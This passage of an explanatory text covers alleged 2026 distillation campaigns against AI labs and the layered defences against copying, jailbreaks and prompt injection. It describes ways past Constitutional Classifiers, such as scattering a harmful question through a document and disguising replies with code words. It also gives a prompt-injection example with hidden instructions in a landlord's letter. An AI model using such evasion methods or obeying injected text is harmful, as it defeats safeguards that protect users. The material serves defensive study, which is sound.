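| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, attributed to six companies |
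| 10 September | Anthropic | Over 151 million exchanges between May and July attributed to Alibaba, with six other companies also accused |
| 30 September | OpenAI | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July |
| 20 November | OpenAI | Action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week |

The figures can't be added together because their units differ too much, and a single exchange might be a one-line question or a long programming task. The agencies' figures are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. MeriTalk reports that the advisory described billions of tokens across "millions of interactions" by six companies in almost two years, yet Anthropic counted 151 million from one company in three months. The agencies may have stopped counting earlier or seen only part of the traffic.

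Anthropic's September figures for individual companies appear in unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a Hong Kong news report:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July | Over 3.4 million |
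| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek's count alone rose from 150,000 in the February report to 80 times that in two weeks of July. Copying may well have grown, but Anthropic had also built new classifiers that could detect more of it, and the September report covers more companies.

The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much was copied. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot's customers thought they were talking to its Kimi chatbot. If Anthropic is right, the companies used the same answers to serve customers and to train their models, so the totals partly reflect how much customers used their products. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models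 Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes some of what those customers unknowingly sent to an American company, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

### Why the requests were hard to spot

The copiers made monitoring much harder by spreading their requests over many accounts. OpenAI's 16,000 requests came from more than 4,000 users, about four each over two days. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or five to six per account per day. No sensible limit on requests per customer would have stopped either campaign. Alibaba's alleged campaign was much cruder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), it peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, roughly 850 each if they were all active.

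Anthropic says it doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers bought access from resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The mixing makes their traffic harder to detect and the totals less certain, since somebody has to decide which requests belonged to the copiers.

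The individual prompts were often harmless. In one example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Any analyst might send that prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The relayed questions were even harder to recognise, because real people had asked them for ordinary reasons.

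Adversarial training does little against requests like these, because refusing a question about sales data would only annoy honest customers. In the July campaign against OpenAI, by contrast, the operators made a request that a model could reasonably refuse. They asked it to decrypt and write out reasoning copied from another conversation, much as Panfilov and colleagues did. OpenAI could train its models to refuse this, but it also blocked people from replaying another user's encrypted reasoning, a protection that works whether or not the model refuses.

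Some of the copying that Anthropic describes involved no suspicious accounts. It says that SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which leaves no trace of the buyer in Anthropic's logs. Copiers who vary their prompts well and keep their accounts unconnected may also escape notice, so the totals in the tables include only detected copying.

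Detection can also flag legitimate users. A loan comparison website might send our bank thousands of applications a day, trying several loan amounts for each customer. To the bank, this would look much like an attacker changing one field at a time to find the weights. The bank could check who owns the website, but a model provider with millions of customers can't easily investigate each heavy user. OpenAI's weekly figure counts the accounts it acted against, some of which may have belonged to people doing nothing wrong.

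### Who was responsible

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence". It compared internet addresses and the technical details attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own systems. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. These claims are precise enough for a court to test, but outsiders can't check them without the data.

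MiniMax, the third company, was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed the campaign. Anthropic released a new model while it was under way, and within 24 hours nearly half of the campaign's traffic had moved to that model. This alone wouldn't prove much, because honest customers also switch to new models. Anthropic also says the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans.

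Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that, in September, Anthropic linked accounts it attributed to Alibaba through a fixed prompt they all used to make Claude write out its reasoning. The shared prompt is good evidence that the accounts belonged to one operation, but it doesn't show who ran it, so the accusation against Alibaba has to depend on other evidence.

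OpenAI gave less evidence. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence in its post, and the company declined to tell him more "for security reasons". OpenAI wasn't sure a single group was behind all of the activity. Panfilov and colleagues were probing the same weakness at the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, they ran their tests in early July, which is also when OpenAI first saw the campaign, at low volume. These researchers and the attackers could have been sending very similar requests in the same week.

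The accused have denied at least some of this. In July, Moonshot said it hadn't made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called the charges in the September advisory groundless and urged Washington to stop making them. These denials don't address the details about accounts and researchers.

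Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in making these accusations because they compete with the accused companies, whose products are often cheaper. Anthropic also supports American limits on chip exports to China, and in its February post it cited the campaigns as an argument for those limits. The advisory would carry more weight if the agencies had investigated independently, and they may have. But Anthropic says it shares its technical findings with the authorities, so the agencies may partly be repeating what the companies told them.

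Still, Anthropic probably didn't invent the campaigns. It gave numbers, dates and methods that a former employee or a business partner could contradict, and reporting the campaigns meant admitting that millions of exchanges had got past its controls. The evidence that large-scale copying occurs is much stronger than the evidence for any one company's share of it.

### How much the copying helped

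Collecting a model's answers doesn't necessarily produce a good model. OpenAI described the July requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful" and, as Tom's Hardware notes, gave no success rate. Anthropic counted exchanges, which measures how much the copiers took. Measuring how much their models improved would require comparing a model trained with the copied answers to the same model trained without them, and only the accused companies could do that.

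Without such a comparison, people disagree about how far copying explains the rapid progress of Chinese models. The American agencies take the strongest position, calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement" (CyberScoop). They also argue that DeepSeek's figure of \$5.6 million for training a model leaves out the cost of the data it got by distillation (unwire.hk). A commentary in Just Security concludes that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that each copied generation of American models gives Chinese developers lasting gains.

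The copiers' behaviour is probably better evidence than any of these statements. If Anthropic's account is accurate, several companies paid resellers, managed thousands of accounts and kept going after bans, and MiniMax redirected its traffic within a day of a new release. They would hardly have done so if the answers weren't useful. The alleged numbers of queries are also far larger than any tested in public. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a student on reconstructed reasoning traces, used at most 25,000 queries. Alibaba's alleged total is about 6,000 times that, so a large company might achieve more than the modest improvements in their experiment.

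Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote a memo in April accusing foreign groups of "industrial-scale" distillation. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he acknowledged in the memo that the resulting models don't have the full capabilities of the originals. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes his view that they appear comparable only "on select benchmarks". A company would be expected to lag in this way whether it had merely copied or had done its own work with fewer chips.

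Some of the reported copying is also too small or too late to explain much. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are about an eighth as many as the 1.2 million problems in the largest public training collections. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI's answers had gone into Moonshot's Kimi K3, and reported that the model was released on 16 July. But the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week later. Only the low-volume activity of early July could have contributed, and Moonshot had little time left to use it. Earlier, undetected copying remains possible.

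OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work. One student saw the exact reasoning traces, while the other saw only the answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer sees. After the first stage of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and with less power the other student did better. OpenAI still thinks that protecting the traces may limit the spread of hacking skills. Because OpenAI hides its traces, it had reason to hope for a clearer result, which makes the mixed one easier to believe. But both students learned from the stronger model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much either gained from copying it.

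The public evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the agencies make. Copied answers probably helped some of these companies, particularly with programming and tool use, which Anthropic says all three of the February campaigns targeted. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress came from copying.

The legal position is unclear for a related reason. LawAI, a research group on AI and law, argues that an ordinary answer is hard to call a trade secret because anyone with an account can get one, but thinks the full hidden reasoning would be different if copiers could obtain it. Anthropic and OpenAI both described attempts to do that in September, so the companies may have a stronger claim over stolen reasoning traces than over the far larger number of ordinary answers.

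A copy can also do harm without being as good as the original, because it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI both warn. Someone who wants a model for hacking has no reason to copy its refusals, and training the original to refuse does not restrain a copy that never learned to. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's operators first targeted the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened Fable's defences.

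## Tests of layered defences

Because attackers who meet a strong safeguard often look for a way round it, developers combine safeguards that work in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth and says it covers training, deployment and monitoring after release. This table matches the weaknesses from earlier sections to safeguards that address them:

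| Weakness | Safeguard | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks unlike those in training | Classifiers that check inputs and outputs | Refusals of some harmless requests |
| Hidden instructions that take over an agent | Limits on what the agent may do | More interruptions, fewer tasks finished |
| Failures that narrow tests miss | Outside testing | Later releases |
| Copying from ordinary answers | Account checks and rate limits | Identity checks and caps on use |
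| Copying from ordinary answers | Coarser or altered outputs | Less useful answers |
| Copying from ordinary answers | Watermarks | Slightly distorted answers |
| Theft of hidden reasoning | Interface rules tying reasoning to its conversation | Lost reasoning when a developer edits the conversation |

### Safeguards against copying

A rate limit caps the number of requests per account, and account checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts. Suppose our bank accepts five applications a month from each verified person. The fraudster who needs 200 queries to run PGD would need 40 months. But someone copying the logistic regression with three fields needs only four applications, so the limit doesn't slow him.

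OpenAI used account checks against the July campaign. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company found related prompt patterns across more than 15,000 users, banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, and tightened its sign-up controls. Such controls create extra paperwork for honest customers and sometimes block their accounts by mistake.

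Coarser outputs reveal less to someone trying to copy the model. If a bank returns only "approved" or "declined", copying its model takes many more queries, but a rejected customer no longer learns how close she came to approval or whether paying off a credit card might have been enough.

An owner can also alter the model's outputs so that a copy trained on them performs worse. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes how to generate reasoning traces that still lead the private model to the right answer but make poor training material. In a talk on the paper, the speaker described a setting in which the private model solved 80% of the problems, while student models trained on its altered traces reached about 45% accuracy, down from 62%. Most of the traces looked reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in those for school problems about money.

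A customer who relies on the reasoning might find those fragments alarming, and a copier could delete the strange traces before training. The speaker accepted that people could get round the method. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a contest between an owner who must keep the answers useful and a student who adapts to the owner's defence. Altered outputs should be tested against a student of this kind because copiers can adapt, just as attackers adapt to jailbreak defences and make static tests of them misleading.

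Watermarks don't prevent copying but can help prove it afterwards. Suppose the bank picks 20 borderline applications and decides each by tossing a coin. A rival's independent model would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 decisions, whereas a copy that had learned them would match most. This works only if the bank can get access to the suspected copy and the copier queried something close to the marked applications. The bank would also have to tell real applicants that a coin toss had decided their loans. Watermarking is easier for a language model's owner, because favouring one harmless wording over another has little effect on users.

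### How much several layers add

Suppose the bank's assistant has an input classifier, a model trained to refuse, and an output classifier, and each lets through 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that passes all three is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001,$$

or 0.1%. But a request in a rare language may get past all three for the same reason, if none of them saw that language in training. If an attack that passes one layer has a 50% chance at each later one, the share is

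$$0.1\times0.5\times0.5=0.025,$$

or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. An attacker who makes 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 9.5% in the first case and 92% in the second.

A fourth layer would divide the failure rate by ten in the first case but only by two in the second. False refusals also accumulate. If each of the three layers wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests, and they err on different requests, together they block about 3%. An owner who adds a layer similar to the existing ones may therefore gain little protection while still adding most of the false refusals that a more distinct layer would.

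Layers are less likely to fail against the same attack if they use different information. A classifier reads the text of a request, while an account check uses the sender's identity and the number of similar requests from related accounts. But testing each layer separately doesn't show how often one attack beats several of them, so the owner needs someone to attack the whole system to measure the combined failure rate.

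### Classifiers around a language model

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a layered defence in which one classifier checks the prompts sent to a language model and another checks its replies. The constitution in the title is a set of written rules about what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medications, and blocks help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

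A language model without safety training turns the rules into training data by writing requests and replies that they allow and others that they forbid. A program then translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. The classifiers are therefore trained on generated attacks, much as in adversarial training, but the owner can change the rules and train new classifiers without retraining the large model.

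The output classifier scores the reply at each token, predicting whether the complete text will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. Customers can therefore read answers as the model writes them, but part of a harmful reply may appear on the screen before the system stops it.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a competition that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which they define as one method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Participants had ten such questions and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on them (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail of an unprotected model.

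One report seemed to show a successful attack. An investigation traced the result to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, which is another reason to test attacks on the whole system.

The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues then built another version and ran automated tests on it with jailbreaks it hadn't trained on. It refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, but the small rise in refusals was measured on the later version, so these results don't establish that one system both resisted prolonged human attack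 and rarely refused harmless requests.

#### Attacks on the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes new tests of the earlier design, in which two kinds of attack got past it. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful question across an innocent-looking document, such as a computer program, and have the model put them together. They could also have the model disguise its reply, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier received only the reply, so it could not detect what the words stood for.

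Disguises used to get past the classifier also make the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive a poor answer. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that some reduce accuracy much less than others, and an attacker is free to look for ones that reduce it even less.

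To catch disguised replies, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the reply alongside it as the model writes. They used this classifier without a separate output classifier. It cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so they also tried a cheaper arrangement with two stages. A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the small one a third of that, the average cost is

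$$\tfrac13+0.1\times1\approx0.43.$$

The saving makes the system less secure. The two-stage system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attack needs to fool only one. If each stage independently catches 90% of attacks, the pair catches 81%, whereas two classifiers that could each block on their own would catch 99%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the small classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, although it then also sent many harmless exchanges to the second stage.

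The tests measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Queries by human attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
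| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The vulnerability rate halved, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the earlier pair, the attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The two-stage result is stronger evidence of an improvement, since the attackers found five vulnerabilities and the earlier rate would have produced about 11. But that test used different questions and a different payment scheme, which could have changed how hard people tried.

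Four of the attacks on the earlier pair got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, and the people who found them reported taking an average of 27 hours. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours. That much time is a large obstacle for someone acting on impulse but a small one for a determined group, especially since one person can find the method and share it.

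No participant found an attack that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts working outside the competition did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort, and an owner who had relied on the competition alone would have missed them.

#### Reading the model's own activations

The final system gets its first look at each exchange almost free. While writing a reply, a language model computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies these by a list of learned weights and adds them up. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the result over the last $M$ tokens:

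$$s_t=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(w\cdot a_{t-k}+b\big)$$

Here $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias, and a high $s_t$ means the text looks harmful. Averaging keeps a single odd token from making a harmless reply look harmful. The probe requires very little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations.

The owner of a private model has an advantage because outsiders can't see the activations or calculate how a change of wording would move the probe's score. The probe and a separate classifier also seemed to detect different signs of harm, so combining them gave more protection than either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a combination of the probe and a separate classifier.

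This system uses one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. If the earlier pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, and the exchange classifier added about 1.5 times that, the final system adds around 1%. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. At that rate it would block about 500 requests in a million, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate of 0.38%. Most of those 500 would still be harmless if attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 were a real attack, at most ten of the 500 would be attacks.

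The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of all the systems tested, and people attacked it for over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule from the section on testing, this is still compatible with one universal jailbreak every 570 hours or so. Ten people working full time would put in 570 hours in a week and a half.

The false refusals affect some customers more than others. People who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. Fortune (2026) gives the example of someone who asks GPT-6 Astra to help find and patch a vulnerability and is refused because the request looks like the start of an attack. An owner can relax the rules for customers it has checked. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's plan to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. A security firm outside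 that group has to put up with the refusals or use another model.

### OpenAI's protection of hidden reasoning

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described a layered defence against copying, meant mainly to protect its models' reasoning traces. One layer is adversarial training to refuse requests for the traces, though the models should still explain their answers when a customer has a legitimate reason to ask. One set of classifiers checks customers' inputs for extraction attempts, and another checks the models' outputs for leaked reasoning.

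O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that the output classifiers also scan the data a model sends to a customer's software before that software receives it. Otherwise, someone copying the model could connect it to their own tool, such as a note-taking program, and prompt it to write its reasoning into the notes, leaving nothing suspicious in the visible answer.

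OpenAI's interface now ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read traces from GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which blocks the method Panfilov and colleagues used. Investigators also look for groups of accounts that seem to work together. OKDiario reports that when they confirm a violation, they act against the whole network and share warning signs with other providers.

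OpenAI tested the defence with automated attackers that adapted to the system's replies. According to IT之家, these attackers had no inside access, and the results combine six attacking models. The figures are average attack success rates:

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
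| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If these rates apply to each attempt, copying now takes far more attempts. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 problems to train their student. To collect 10,000 traces from current requests, a copier would previously have needed about 44,000 attempts and would now need about 1.1 million. The extra requests cost money and give the investigators more to notice, so a refusal that works most of the time also makes the account checks more effective. The calculation fails if a few methods work nearly every time and the rest never do, because a copier who found one that works could keep using it.

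The model and its safeguards changed together, so the figures don't show how much each layer contributed. Extraction of earlier reasoning fell 270-fold, while extraction of current reasoning fell about 25-fold. The interface rule could explain part of that difference, since it applies only to reasoning that the customer's software sends back in a later request. Better classifiers could also explain it.

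OpenAI could measure how much each layer contributes by testing the old model with the new safeguards, then switching off one layer at a time. It says it is applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so it may soon have results for the first part of this experiment. The test it has already run was also internal. Outsiders found several of the weaknesses that the new rules address, including one in how the system shortens long conversations, and the automated attackers may have missed others of that kind.

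Tom's Hardware reported that, in September, OpenAI had not yet brought the partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard. Someone trying to copy a model needs access only to the least protected version. None of these rules stops Zhang and colleagues' method, which needs only ordinary answers and summaries.

#### What the rules cost developers

Many honest developers cut old messages from a conversation to save money, correct a mistake in their instructions, or move a conversation to a cheaper model. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, from GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's interface drops the stored reasoning in such cases. It does the same if the conversation moves to a different user account or organisation. The model then continues without its earlier reasoning, so the developer may pay for the same work twice.

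Anthropic has a similar rule. According to its *Preserved thinking*, newer Claude models accept a trace only if nothing before it has changed, including the list of tools the model may use. Otherwise, the developer can choose whether the interface rejects the request or drops the reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 can read traces from Claude Opus 5 but not the reverse, so a conversation keeps its reasoning when a developer moves it to the newer model but not when they move it back. The check on earlier messages applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, presumably to avoid breaking existing software.

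O'Shei objects more broadly that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an agent is going wrong, because the reasoning is often the first sign of trouble. Without it, a faulty agent may run longer and do something destructive. At our bank, an engineer might see from the reasoning that an assistant had misunderstood a rule about closing accounts before it closed any.

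This is a real loss, though the owner could reduce it by monitoring the reasoning and warning the customer when something looks wrong. The customer would then depend on the owner's judgement about a failure in the owner's own product.

#### Copiers who go elsewhere

Anthropic says that its new safeguards cut the data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%, and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports these figures alongside anonymous claims that the restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for those claims, but copiers do have a reason to switch to a less protected model. An owner with better safeguards than its rivals may therefore reduce copying of its own model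 much more than it reduces copying overall.

Two hours can also be long enough for an attacker to collect the answers it needs. At the peak rate that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, nearly three million exchanges a day, a campaign would collect close to 250,000 answers in that time, about ten times the 25,000 queries used in the largest experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Objections to more filters

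Adding a classifier may only move the problem from the model to the classifier, which is also a learned model with adversarial examples of its own. Nasr and colleagues successfully attacked separate detectors, which is good evidence for this. The hours of work needed to beat Constitutional Classifiers are evidence that some learned filters are much better than others, but they don't refute the objection, since people beat the earlier versions and have had less time to try the final one.

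Ari Karchmer argued in 2023 that watching customers' queries cannot provably stop them from extracting a model. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. If a copier sends applications drawn from exactly the same distribution as theirs, the monitor will also flag him 1% of the time. Making it strict enough to catch him half the time would also block half of the honest customers.

Four ordinary applications are enough to copy the three-field logistic regression, so no monitor can protect that model without also turning away people who want a loan. Copying larger models takes more queries, and a copier limited to natural-looking queries may need more still. The monitor can then force the copier to spend time and money on accounts, which may make copying unprofitable. This protection depends on the copier's budget, and the companies accused in 2026 apparently had large budgets.

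### Limiting what a deceived model can do

An agent's owner can also assume that some attack will fool the model, and design the system to limit the damage. CaMeL, a design from 2025, takes this approach to prompt injection. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks this against written rules before taking any action.

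Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to summarise a letter from her landlord and save the summary. The letter contains hidden instructions to send her bank statement to a stranger. The model that reads the letter may follow them, but it has no way to send anything. The plan was complete before the model read the letter, and it doesn't include sending a statement. The protection comes from the software's rules, so it doesn't depend on whether the attack resembles one from training or how many times the attacker tries.

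The summary can still be wrong. If the hidden text contains an instruction to write that the rent has gone up by 200, the customer may pay the increase. The design limits what the model can do with the customer's money and data, but has much less control over what the model writes to her.

The restrictions also make the assistant less useful. If the customer writes "do whatever my accountant's email asks", the assistant can't make a full plan until it has read the email, which is where an attacker would put instructions. The software can refuse or ask her to approve each step. If it asks twenty times a day, she will probably start approving without reading, and the protection will depend on her noticing a bad request.

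Someone at the bank also has to write the rules. A rule that statements may go only to the customer would stop the theft, but it would also stop her from sending one to her accountant. A looser rule that allows any address in her contacts would let her do that, but an attacker who got himself added to her contacts could then receive her statements too.

The bank can limit the damage from its scoring model in a similar way. The fraudster in the section on copying sent 20 bad applications and got about five approved. If each loan is for 20,000, he takes 100,000. If the bank lends no more than 2,000 without checking payslips, the same five approvals bring him 10,000, although the model is as easy to fool as before. Honest borrowers who want more than 2,000 have to provide payslips and wait for the bank to check them.
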